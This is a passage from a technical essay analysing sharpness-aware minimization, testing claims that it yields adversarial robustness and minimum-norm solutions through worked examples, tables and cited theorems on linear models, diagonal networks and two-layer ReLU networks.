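With ‖W₁‖ = 2.27, an image of length 10 and ρ = 0.1, the weight shifts would be able to imitate any input change of length up to 0.44. That is 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit of 32/255 in most tests of SAM. But this protects the network only if the loss on that image stays low under every such shift. Training with SAM does not guarantee this, and in its usual form SAM computes one shift for a whole batch. The shift that would imitate an attack on one image is specific to that image, and the shared shift may be very different. By this argument 1-SAM should protect better than SAM with large groups,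 but Zhang and colleagues did not compare group sizes in their robustness tests.

The conversion also assumes that every entry of W₁ can change separately. A convolutional layer, the usual first layer of an image network, applies the same few weights at every position. Suppose the layer has a single weight k and takes two pixels as input, and the rest of the network subtracts the results, so that f = kx₁ − kx₂. When the pixels are equal, changing k does not change the output, but changing one pixel does. The bound therefore fails if the gradient is taken with respect to k, the only weight that training can change. The correlation in Ma and Ying's convolutional network suggests that such cancellation is not typical.

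The bound also applies only to the gradient at a training image. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby inputs by assuming that the weight gradient does not grow too much within some distance of the solution. The region where their result holds shrinks as ‖W₁‖ grows, for the same reason as before. The result therefore covers a test image only if it lies close enough to a training image.

### The robust-feature model

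Zhang and colleagues also offer a different explanation, in which SAM makes a classifier rely more on features that are hard to attack. They use a data model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has n + 1 features:

- The robust feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A small change cannot reverse its sign.
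- Each of the n non-robust features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Individually they reveal little about the label, but together they can be very informative. An attacker who can change each of them by more than η can make them all point, on average, to the wrong label.

In Tsipras and colleagues' version, the non-robust features together give over 99% accuracy. They proved that a standard linear classifier then has less than 1% accuracy under an attack with ε = 2η, while adversarial training produces a classifier that relies only on x₁ and has accuracy p with or without the attack.

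Zhang and colleagues measure reliance on the robust feature by the ratio

W_R = w₁/(w₂ + … + w_{n+1})

and prove that accuracy under attack rises with W_R, up to the value that adversarial training reaches. To find W_R for each method, they set every non-robust weight to 1. The non-robust features then add up to a normal variable with mean ηny and variance n, and the classifier's accuracy is

pΦ((ηn + w₁)/√n) + (1 − p)Φ((ηn − w₁)/√n)

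where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is highest where its derivative with respect to w₁ is zero, at w₁ = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2η). An attack that lowers the useful mean of each non-robust feature from η to η − ε has the same effect as replacing η in this formula. The results are:

- standard training: W_R = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2nη)
- adversarial training, for ε < η: W_R = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2n(η − ε))
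- SAM, for small ε: W_R ≈ (standard value) × (1 + ⅔ε²)

SAM maximises the worst accuracy between w₁ − ε and w₁ + ε, where ε is the limit on the weight shift. Accuracy falls more gently above the optimum than below it, so the best w₁ for SAM is slightly above the optimum.

### A worked case

With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and n = 100, the robust feature alone gives 90% accuracy and the non-robust features alone give 84%. Under standard training, w₁ = ln 9/0.2 = 10.99, so W_R = 0.110. The table compares standard training with adversarial training at ε = 0.05 and SAM at ε = 0.1. The last column gives accuracy when an attacker changes each non-robust feature by 0.05.

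| Training | W_R | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1099 | 92.99% | 87.80% |
| Adversarial | 0.2197 | 91.09% | 90.13% |
| SAM | 0.1106 | 92.99% | 87.85% |

Adversarial training doubles W_R, which lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.3 points. SAM raises W_R by 0.7% and accuracy under attack by 0.05 points.

Zhang and colleagues combine their formulas to find the SAM limit that would give the same W_R as adversarial training:

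2 + 3/ε_SAM² ≈ 2η/ε_AT

For ε_AT = 0.05, this gives ε_SAM = 1.22, about 24 times as large. They conclude that SAM's perturbations are more moderate. But ε_SAM limits changes to weights and ε_AT limits changes to inputs, so their ratio depends on the scale of the weights. Also, 1.22 is well above the small values of ε for which they derived the SAM formula.

### What the proofs assume about the weights

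Setting the non-robust weights to 1 is harmless for standard and adversarial training, because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither the predictions nor W_R. For SAM, however, the predicted effect depends on the choice of scale, because a shift of 0.1 matters ten times less if all the weights are ten times larger. If the scale were free, enlarging every weight could make the effect of SAM's shifts arbitrarily small, and the best W_R would approach the standard value.

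The normalisation also limits which weights SAM can shift. In the proofs, SAM moves only w₁ and leaves the other 100 weights at exactly 1, whereas in practice it shifts all of them. Wei and colleagues state the normalisation in the main text of the earlier workshop version. Zhang and colleagues' later paper gives it only in the appendix and presents its theorems in terms of W_R, which makes them look independent of scale.

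This choice can determine whether SAM relies more or less on the robust feature. Suppose instead that SAM can shift every weight but the length of the whole weight vector stays fixed, so that a shift matters only by turning the vector. From the standard solution in the worked case, a turn of 0.1 radians towards the robust feature lowers accuracy from 92.99% to 92.79%, and an equal turn away from it lowers accuracy to 92.81%. The turn towards the robust feature lowers accuracy slightly more, so SAM would protect against it by relying slightly less on that feature. Theorem 4.4 of the paper, which states that SAM always raises W_R, therefore holds under the normalisation in its proof but not for SAM in general.

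There is also an algebraic slip in the size of the effect. The derivative of the accuracy contains the factor e^(−w₁²/(2n)), but the proof uses e^(−w₁²), which falls much faster as w₁ grows. With the correct factor, the same derivation gives

W_R ≈ (standard value) × (1 + ε²/(3n))

For n = 100, the increase is 1/200 of what the published formula gives, or about 0.003% in the worked case. SAM still raises W_R under the proof's normalisation, but by a negligible amount.

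### Predicted and measured effects

Even the published formula predicts a much smaller gain than the experiments found. SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 points on CIFAR-100. In the worked case, setting the limit to 0.4 raises accuracy under attack by 0.7 points with the published formula and by less than 0.01 points with the corrected one. An artificial two-class problem cannot predict accuracy on real images, but the mechanism has almost no effect even in the model built to demonstrate it, so the model is weak evidence for a large effect elsewhere.

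Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that W_R does not carry over directly to networks with several layers, though they believe the insight does. SAM may still make deep networks rely on more robust features, for reasons their model leaves out. The model's classifier is linear, so SAM cannot change its Jacobian, and most of SAM's benefit under label noise comes from its effect on the Jacobian. The model also maximises accuracy directly, whereas real networks minimise a smooth loss that depends on the size of their outputs.

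The first-layer bound is a more promising explanation, because it applies to deep networks and allows SAM to reduce the input gradient substantially. It would also fit the finding that SAM protects mainly against very small changes, for which the gradient predicts the change in output well. Researchers could test it by measuring ‖W₁‖, the first-layer gradient and the input gradient in otherwise identical networks trained with SGD and SAM, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. The explanation would fail if SAM lowered the first-layer gradient only by letting ‖W₁‖ grow.

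## Does it lead to minimum-norm solutions?

The claim that SAM implicitly penalises weight norms can mean three different things:

- SAM lowers some norms during training.
- SAM acts like weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.
- SAM selects the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest weights among all those that fit the training data.

Baek and colleagues found that SAM shrank the last-layer weights and their inputs in a ResNet-18, which supports the first version. This does not establish the other two, because one layer's weights can shrink while the rest grow. The argument for robust minimum-norm solutions depends on the third version, which can be tested exactly in linear regression.

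### Linear regression

A linear model ⟨w, x⟩ with more weights than training examples usually has infinitely many exact fits. The gradient of the squared loss on an example is always a multiple of its input xᵢ. SAM computes the gradient at shifted weights, which changes only the multiple. Every SAM update is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs, and if the weights start at zero, they always are too. Only one exact fit has this form. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, which increases the norm, so this fit is the minimum-norm solution.

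SAM started from zero weights therefore leads to the minimum-norm solution, but plain gradient descent does too, for the same reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that all gradient-based methods share this bias in linear models with more weights than examples.

A different starting point shows whether SAM itself moves the weights towards the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, and the weights start at (0, 5). The second weight never affects the output, so its gradient is zero, even at SAM's shifted weights. Gradient descent ends at (1, 5) and SAM ends close to it, while the minimum-norm solution is (1, 0). Weight decay with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1 would shrink the second weight from 5 to about 0.7 in 1,000 steps and eventually to zero, but the fit would be slightly imperfect, with a first weight of 0.98.

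SAM ends near (1, 5) but not exactly there, because its shift has a fixed length. With ρ = 0.1, it overshoots the exact fit at every step, and the first weight alternates between 0.995 and 1.005. A smaller learning rate reduces this oscillation. SAM's objective has the same value at every exact fit of a linear model, so it cannot correct the second weight either.

The same holds for linear classification. If a linear model can fit every label, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so only their final direction matters. The counterpart of the minimum-norm solution is the max-margin solution, which has the smallest norm among all weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Moon, Si and Yun (2026) proved in *Minor First, Major Last* that, in the limit of very small learning rates, SAM converges to the max-margin direction for almost every such data set, from any starting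 point and with any radius. Gradient descent was already known to converge to the same direction.

Even if SAM did prefer minimum-norm solutions, this would not explain its best accuracy under label noise, because the model reaches that accuracy before it fits the wrong labels.

### The likeness to ridge regression

Baek and colleagues support the second version for linear models. They write that weight decay and SAM's change to the logit scale have equivalent effects there, and base this on the limit the two methods share, the mean of the inputs multiplied by their labels. Ridge regression has the solution

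(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀt

where the rows of X are the inputs and t contains the labels. When λ is very large, XᵀX hardly matters and the solution is approximately Xᵀt/λ, which points in the direction of the same mean. Logistic regression with strong weight decay behaves similarly, with weights close to the mean divided by 4λ.

Baek and colleagues leave out the factor 1/λ, so their formula doesn't show that only the directions agree. On their artificial data, 1-SAM started from zero reaches a weight norm of about 4 after 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and an unlimited radius, and the norm keeps growing. Logistic regression with λ = 10 has a weight norm of about 0.01. The first step of gradient descent from zero also points in the shared direction, so this limit is not specific to SAM and weight decay.

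At moderate settings, ridge regression and 1-SAM lead to different solutions. Suppose a regression problem has inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), both with label 1. The only weight vector that fits both exactly is (1, 0). Ridge regression gives (0.6, 0.2) with λ = 1 and (0.020, 0.010) with λ = 100. As λ grows, its solution gradually turns towards the direction of the mean input and fits the data less well. 1-SAM with a small learning rate ends at (1, 0) for every value of ρ.

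The comparison with weight decay is still partly right, because both methods delay the point at which badly fitted examples dominate the gradient. In the earlier example with margins of 3 and −1, 1-SAM raised the ratio of the clean gradient to the noisy one from 0.065 to 0.135. Halving the weights, as weight decay might, raises it to 0.29 by bringing both margins closer to zero. But the two methods affect the weight norm in opposite ways. In the earlier calculation with 40% label noise, 1-SAM let the useful weight grow further than gradient descent did, whereas weight decay would have stopped it sooner.

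### When the flattest solution has the smallest norm

Sharpness can affect which exact fit SAM reaches only if the fits differ in sharpness, which requires a model with more than one layer. In the simplest such model, the output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the loss is ½(uv − c)². At any exact fit, the largest curvature is u² + v², which is also the squared weight norm, so the flattest solutions are the minimum-norm solutions. For c = 4, the solution (4, 1) has curvature 17, while (2, 2) has curvature 8, the lowest possible.

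The earlier example of one SAM update was the case c = 0, where the minimum-norm solution is the origin. Dai and colleagues proved that SAM drifts towards the origin. This drift is the clearest case in which the third version of the claim is true and SAM differs from ordinary training.

The link between SAM and minimum-norm solutions does not extend to networks in general, because SAM reduces curvature. Wen and colleagues proved that full-batch SAM reduces the largest curvature, while SAM with one example per batch reduces the total curvature. With squared loss, the total curvature at an exact fit is the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples, where ∇f is the network Jacobian. SAM with one example per batch therefore favours a Jacobian with a small norm. J-SAM also penalises this norm in the two-layer network.

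A Jacobian with a small norm implies small weights in some models but not in others. In linear regression, the Jacobian is the input, whatever the weights are, so SAM does not favour small weights over large ones. In a model that multiplies two weights together, the Jacobian's norm equals the norm of the weights. In a two-layer linear network, the first-layer weights affect the Jacobian's norm only through their outputs on the training inputs.

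The drift is also slow. Wen and colleagues' theorem covers on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, or 4,000 when η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Most of the drift happens after the loss has become very small.

### Balanced factors

The weights u and v can also be vectors or matrices that the model multiplies together. The data do not determine their relative size, because enlarging one and shrinking the other to match leaves the output unchanged. Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, studied the difference between their squared norms. With very small steps, SGD never changes this difference. Under SAM, it changes at the rate

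d/dt ½(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) ≈ ρ(‖g_u‖² − ‖g_v‖²)/√(‖g_u‖² + ‖g_v‖²)

where g_u and g_v are the gradients for the two factors. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the reverse, so the larger factor usually has the smaller gradient. The difference then shrinks.

SAM therefore favours balanced norms here rather than small ones. If the product stays fixed, balancing the factors also lowers the total norm, as when (4, 1) becomes (2, 2). But the product also changes during training, so the total norm can rise even as the factors become more equal.

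With three or more factors, even balance is less certain. Cao, Atarashi and Kashima (2025), in *Unpacking the Implicit Norm Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Tensorized Models*, measured imbalance as the spread of the factors' squared norms around their average. They showed that SAM reduces the spread when the smaller factors have larger gradients and increases it when the larger factors do. The spread fell in their experiments, but they proved only that large differences between pairs shrink locally. The spread also doesn't measure total size. If three factors have squared norms of 2, 10 and 18, rescaling them to about 7.1 each without changing their product would reduce the spread to zero, but so would increasing all three to 18.

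Noise in the data speeds up balancing in both studies because it enlarges the difference between the gradients. Li and colleagues suggest this fits SAM's advantage on data with outliers. However, they randomly perturb the target values, so the result does not directly concern wrong class labels.

They also turned the effect into an explicit regulariser for LoRA, which fine-tunes language models by writing each change to a weight matrix as a product of two small matrices. The regulariser improved test performance and avoided 95% of SAM's extra computation. Balance is therefore useful even without SAM, at least for this kind of model.

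### Sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network makes the same predictions as a linear model, ⟨β, x⟩, but each coefficient βⱼ is the product of two weights, uⱼ and vⱼ. For a given βⱼ, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is 2|βⱼ|. The solution with the smallest weight norm is therefore the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm of β, the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising this norm favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. For an input (1, 2) with label 2, the exact fit with the smallest ordinary (ℓ2) norm is β = (0.4, 0.8), while the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1).

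Andriushchenko and Flammarion build on a known result about such networks with squared loss. If all the weights start at a size α, gradient descent with very small steps finds an exact fit with a low ℓ1 norm when α is small and one with a low ℓ2 norm when α is large. They proved that SAM ends where gradient descent would have ended from a smaller start. On average over the coefficients, the effective size is roughly

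- 1-SAM: α · exp(−ρS)
- full-batch SAM: α · exp(−ρS/n)

where S is the training loss added up over the whole run and n is the number of examples. If ρS = 1 and n = 50, 1-SAM reduces the effective α to 37% of its actual value, and full-batch SAM only to 98%. In their experiment on a sparse problem, 1-SAM did much better on new data than gradient descent, while full-batch SAM did about the same as gradient descent.

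This is evidence for a weaker form of the third version. SAM ends closer to the minimum-norm solution than gradient descent does from the same start, but does not reach it. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) also reports that the ℓ1 norm predicts how well these networks perform on new data, in a regression task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero.

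Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw something similar in a network with 100 ReLU units fitted to 12 points. SAM produced simpler curves than ordinary training, apparently using fewer units, and the curves varied less between random initialisations.

It is less clear that the theorem explains SAM's benefit in large networks. S accumulates fastest when the loss is high, so SAM should have most of its effect early in training, but in their switching experiment, using SAM only early gave no benefit. They argue that the total loss over the last epochs can be enough. This would explain why using SAM late helps, but not why using it only early doesn't. The theorem also concerns SAM without rescaling.

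### Minor features first

Moon and colleagues analysed the same networks with logistic loss and with rescaling. Gradient descent is known to converge to the ℓ1 max-margin direction in this case. They proved that SAM converges to the same direction if the loss goes to zero and the direction settles. SAM's path there can still be very different from that of gradient descent.

They studied a single training example whose features μⱼ have different sizes, with both layers starting at the same weights wⱼ. Apart from a common factor that affects only the speed of training, each coefficient grows at the rate

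2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/N), where N = √2 · √(Σ μⱼ²wⱼ²)

Without SAM, ρ = 0 and the largest feature always grows fastest. With SAM, features of size N/(2ρ) grow fastest. When the weights are small, N is small, and SAM slows the growth of large features most. The table gives the initial growth rates for features 1 and 2 with ρ = 1. Rates can be compared only within a row.

| Method and starting weight | Feature of size 1 | Feature of size 2 |
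|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, any start | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| SAM, 0.2 | −1.2 | −8.6 |
| SAM, 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SAM, 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

From a start of 0.7, the network relies on the smaller feature at first, although the ℓ1 max-margin solution uses only the larger one. As the weights grow, N grows too, and the network shifts to the larger feature. From a start of 0.2, both coefficients shrink to zero, so SAM produces very small weights but the network never learns to classify the example.

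In this model, SAM temporarily favours minor features, and no norm describes that preference. Moon and colleagues found that, with more than two features, a minor feature's coefficient can be more than ten times the major one's before the major one overtakes it. They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST and found that it relied more on faint and background pixels under SAM than under gradient descent. This resembles Springer and colleagues' finding that SAM improves features that SGD neglects.

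The contrast with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's theorem probably comes from the rescaling and the loss function. A rescaled shift keeps its full length even when the weights are small, so it can reverse their sign.

### Low-rank features and growing weights

In ReLU networks, SAM can simplify the features while the weights grow. In the small network where Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the weight norm rise with ρ, SAM lowered the rank of the features from 19 to 4. The units that SAM switches off add nothing to the Jacobian, so SAM can shrink the Jacobian without making the weights small.

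SAM also lowered the ranks in most of the larger networks they examined. Halfway through a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank was 412 with standard training and 346 with SAM. One exception was an MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions or attention, whose rank rose from 301 to 477 three quarters of the way through. In their ResNet experiments, the rank kept falling as ρ increased, but test error fell and then rose. This is further evidence that a low rank is a side effect of SAM.

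The weight norm can grow substantially in large networks too. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* gives these measurements for two networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network and training | Largest curvature | Weight norm | Activation norm, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, standard | 738.8 | 269.3 | 138.1 |
| Vision transformer, SAM | 20.9 | 353.8 | 97.2 |
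| MLP-Mixer, standard | 1644.4 | 197.6 | 74.9 |
| MLP-Mixer, SAM | 22.5 | 389.9 | 216.1 |

SAM made both networks much flatter and more accurate, but raised the weight norm by 31% in one and nearly doubled it in the other. The researchers tuned weight decay before adding SAM and then kept it fixed, so weaker weight decay does not explain the larger norms. These results contradict the second version of the claim as a general rule. The last column also limits the first version, because the activations in the last block became smaller in the vision transformer but almost three times as large in the MLP-Mixer.

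### What a weight norm means with normalisation layers

Most image networks contain normalisation layers, which turn a signal a into

γ(a − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and spread, and γ and β are trainable. Multiplying the weights that produce a by ten also multiplies a, μ and σ by ten, so the output stays the same. (This is slightly inexact because implementations add a small constant to σ.) The norm of those weights therefore has no effect on what the network computes. They also have no minimum-norm solution, because halving them always gives an equally good fit with a smaller norm.

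The size of these weights does affect sharpness. Making them ten times larger makes the gradient ten times smaller and the curvature a hundred times smaller, because a shift of fixed length ρ turns the weight vector by a smaller angle. So a network can become flatter in SAM's sense just by enlarging these weights.

A short calculation shows that SAM pushes in this direction. Let w be the weights before a normalisation layer. Changing only their length does not change the loss, so the gradient g at w is perpendicular to w. A step of gradient descent then increases ‖w‖² by η²‖g‖². SAM's gradient g′ is perpendicular to the shifted weights w + ε instead, which gives

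‖w − ηg′‖² = ‖w‖² + 2ηg′·ε + η²‖g′‖²

The middle term is positive whenever the loss at the shifted point is still rising in the direction of the shift. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and two parallel gradients of length 0.05, SAM increases ‖w‖² by 0.000525, which is 21 times as much as gradient descent does. For these weights, SAM does the opposite of weight decay. This may contribute to the growth in the table above, but the calculation does not apply directly to most weights in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, because these models normalise the inputs to their blocks.

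In these networks, weight decay shrinks w without simplifying the function, but smaller weights turn by a larger angle at each step. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* lists weight decay among the settings that determine how noisy SGD is in them. Wen and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent with weight decay reduces the curvature measured after rescaling the weights to length one. If SAM and weight decay have similar benefits here, a smaller weight norm is not the reason.

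This problem does not affect the quantities that Baek and colleagues measured in ResNet-18. No normalisation follows the last layer, so its weights affect the size of the outputs. The activations that enter it depend on γ and β in the preceding normalisation layers, so SAM can shrink these activations without shrinking the convolutional weights.

SAM's shift also seems to matter most for γ and β. In *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) restricted the shift to these parameters, typically about 0.1% of the total, but still updated all the weights. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network reached 80.7% accuracy with SGD, 83.1% with ordinary SAM and 84.2% with the restricted shift. A small vision transformer reached 64.4% with standard training, 66.6% with SAM and 69.1% with the restricted shift. The restricted version also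 lowered the rank of the features and gave some robustness to adversarial inputs.

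## Are minimum-norm solutions harder to fool?

Even when SAM leads to a minimum-norm solution, this protects against adversarial inputs only if such solutions are harder to fool. Minimum-norm linear models are harder to fool if the norm suits the attack, but minimising the norm of a ReLU network can make it much easier to fool.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so its decision boundary is the set of inputs where ⟨w, x⟩ = 0. An attacker who moves x by a distance s can change the output by at most s‖w‖, which happens when the move is parallel to w. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore

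|⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖

If two classifiers give the same output on x, the one with the smaller norm is harder to fool there.

Suppose the only training point is x = (2, 1), with target 1. The table compares three weight vectors that fit it exactly.

| Weights | Norm | Largest output change for an ℓ2 change of 0.1 | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.447 | 0.045 | 2.24 |
| (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
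| (1, −1) | 1.414 | 0.141 | 0.71 |

The first is the minimum-norm solution. The distance from x to its boundary equals the length of x, which is the largest possible for a linear classifier of this form because the boundary always passes through the origin.

A smaller norm indicates greater robustness only when the outputs are equal. Dividing (1, −1) by 10 gives a norm of 0.141, below the minimum-norm solution's, but the output falls to 0.1 and the distance to the boundary is still 0.71. Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor changes neither its decisions nor its robustness. The max-margin solution avoids this problem by minimising the norm while requiring a margin of at least 1, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent and SAM both converge to this solution's direction, so neither ends up with an advantage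 in robustness.

### Matching the norm to the attack

The ℓ2 norm is the right measure only for attacks with an ℓ2 limit. For attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, the right measure is the ℓ1 norm. The weights (0.5, 0) also fit the same training point exactly. Their ℓ1 norm is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for (0.4, 0.2), so an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.05 instead of 0.06. Under an ℓ2 limit of the same size, (0.4, 0.2) is better, because the output moves by at most 0.045 instead of 0.05.

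The mismatch can be severe when there are many inputs. If all p weights have the same size, the ℓ1 norm is √p times the ℓ2 norm, or about 55 times for a CIFAR image with 3,072 values. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that adding inputs can make the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit of a linear regression less robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and their bound on the damage grows with √p.

The optimiser also affects which norm ends up small. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that in linear classifiers, gradient descent maximises the ℓ2 margin, while other steepest-descent methods maximise the margin in their own norms. A bias towards small ℓ2 norms therefore does not guarantee robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks that researchers use most often.

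### The best defence in linear regression

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that adversarial training selects the minimum-norm fit for attack limits up to a threshold, which they derived exactly. Above that threshold, the minimum-norm fit is no longer optimal for adversarial training.

With one training point, the reason is easy to see. For x = (2, 1), the best weights are a multiple a of (0.4, 0.2), which gives an output of a and a norm of a/√5. The worst error under an attack with limit ε is then, for a between 0 and 1,

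(1 − a) + εa/√5

This is a straight line in a. If ε is below √5 (about 2.24), the line slopes down, and the best choice is a = 1, the minimum-norm fit. If ε is above √5, the best choice is a = 0, and the prediction doesn't depend on the input. The threshold is the length of the input, because a stronger attacker could move the input past the origin. Ridge regression instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ/5) here, which is 0.91 for λ = 0.5 and approaches the exact fit only as λ goes to zero.

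The threshold is harder to compute with more examples, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that it grew relative to the length of the inputs in all five of their test problems as they increased the number of inputs per example. They also showed that, for an exact fit, an attack on new data raises the root mean squared error by at most ε‖w‖. The minimum-norm fit has the smallest such bound of all exact fits.

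A model that does not fit the training data exactly can still predict better than one that does. With 1,000 inputs, tuned adversarial training had a clearly lower test error than the minimum-norm fit when predicting a wheat trait from genes. The gap nearly closed with more inputs.

The minimum norm can also be large. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derived a lower limit on the sum of the ordinary and adversarial risks (the average losses without and with an attack). For a linear model with loss ½r², where r is the error, the limit is ε²‖w‖²/6. If accurate predictions require large weights, no accurate linear model is robust. The limit is higher for curved functions. For example, with ⟨w, x⟩ = 1 and ε‖w‖ = 0.1, an attack can change ⟨w, x⟩ by 0.1 but its square by 0.21.

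### Why the argument seems to extend to ReLU networks

A two-layer ReLU network has the output

f(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ)

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights and biases by c > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, such as c². Much as with a linear classifier, the max-margin problem for such a network is to minimise the norm ‖θ‖ of all its weights and biases, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary training with logistic loss is biased towards solutions of this problem. They also noted that a large margin relative to the norm guarantees some robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

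For two layers, the guarantee takes three steps:

1. An input change of length s changes the contribution of unit j by at most |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖s.
2. The product |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ is at most ½(vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²).
3. Adding up the units, the output changes by at most ½‖θ‖²s.

If the margin is 1, an attacker must move the input by at least 2/‖θ‖². A smaller norm raises this minimum, but the true distance to the decision boundary may be much longer, so a network with a smaller norm may still have the shorter true distance.

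### A smaller norm and a closer boundary

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) give an example with d training points in d dimensions. Point j has the value √d in coordinate j and zero elsewhere. Half the points have the label +1 and half have −1. With d = 100, each point has length 10.

Their two networks each have one unit per training point, with the point's label as the outgoing weight vⱼ. Units in the first network have weights 2xⱼ/100 and bias −1, while those in the second have weights xⱼ/100 and no bias. In both networks, every training point has a margin of exactly 1. A third network, which is not in their example, has the same margins but merges the units of each class into one, with weights equal to the sum of that class's points divided by 100.

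The table gives the norm after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to make it as small as possible without changing the outputs.

| Network | Norm | Guaranteed distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, with bias | 14.3 | 0.01 | at least 5 |
| One unit per point, no bias | 4.5 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.0 |

The guarantee improves as the norm falls, while the true distance gets shorter.

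In the first network, the negative bias keeps every unit off except the one for the current point, and an attacker has to move the input by 5 to switch on another. Without the bias, the other 99 units are exactly at their threshold, so adding 0.2 to each of the 50 coordinates of the opposite class switches on 50 units at once. Each lowers the output by 0.02, and together they cancel the whole margin, although the input has moved by only 1.41. The bias and the separate units that make the first network robust also increase its norm, so minimising the norm removes them.

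### The general theorems and their assumptions

Vardi and colleagues proved that this is more than a feature of one example. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained with logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It makes these assumptions about the data:

- All inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another.
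- Each class makes up at least some fixed share of the examples.
- The number of examples m is limited. For exactly perpendicular inputs, m can be at most (d + 1)/3, which is 33 for d = 100.

Under these conditions, robust networks exist for which an attack must have a length of order √d. But if gradient flow fits the data, it converges in direction to a network that an attack of length of order √(d/m) can fool. Apart from its sign, the attack is the same for every example. It is a multiple of the sum of each input times its label, so it also works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on the same data.

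The proof uses only the first-order conditions for a minimum-norm solution, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Gradient flow is known to satisfy these in the limit, so the proof does not require it to find the true minimum-norm solution. Any such solution also satisfies them, so the result covers minimum-norm solutions as well as other points that meet the conditions.

The limit on the number of examples may not be essential. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, at least 92% of the training points had close to the smallest margin, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all of those points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could only memorise them. The theorem also concerns attacks on training inputs, whereas robust accuracy is usually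 measured on test inputs.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limitations in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. The training set may be much larger than d. They proved that every network satisfying the KKT conditions, however wide, classifies new examples accurately, but that an attack of order √(d/k) changes its predictions on almost all of them. As before, a robust network exists. It has one unit per cluster and a negative bias, and withstands any attack shorter than √d/8.

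Vulnerability therefore grows with the number of clusters. With few clusters, the theorem does not imply a serious weakness. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the two quantities are of order 10 and 100, ignoring constants. Intuitively, the trained network behaves like a linear classifier that adds up evidence for all the clusters. This is accurate enough for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can add a little false evidence in every cluster's direction at once. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies similar clustered data and also attributes the weakness to gradient descent averaging the features of different clusters.

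These shared perturbations are a different kind of weakness from the one SAM seems to remove. Crawford and colleagues found that SAM's advantage at 1/255 came largely from eliminating attacks that exploited quirks of a single network. A bias towards small norms would not explain that, because the attacks in these theorems work on every network that meets the conditions.

### The result depends on the architecture

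The same data can favour robust solutions if the network uses a different activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. For an input of length 1, it multiplies the ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, so a unit responds weakly to inputs that are not closely aligned with its weights. With p = 1, it is the ordinary ReLU.

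The norm each solution needs may explain why this helps. Suppose a class has 50 clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, and the network must output 1 at each centre. The table gives the sum of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ over the units, which is half the smallest possible squared norm.

| Activation | One unit for the average of the clusters | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (p = 1) | 7.1 | 50 |
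| Polynomial, p = 3 | 353.6 | 50 |

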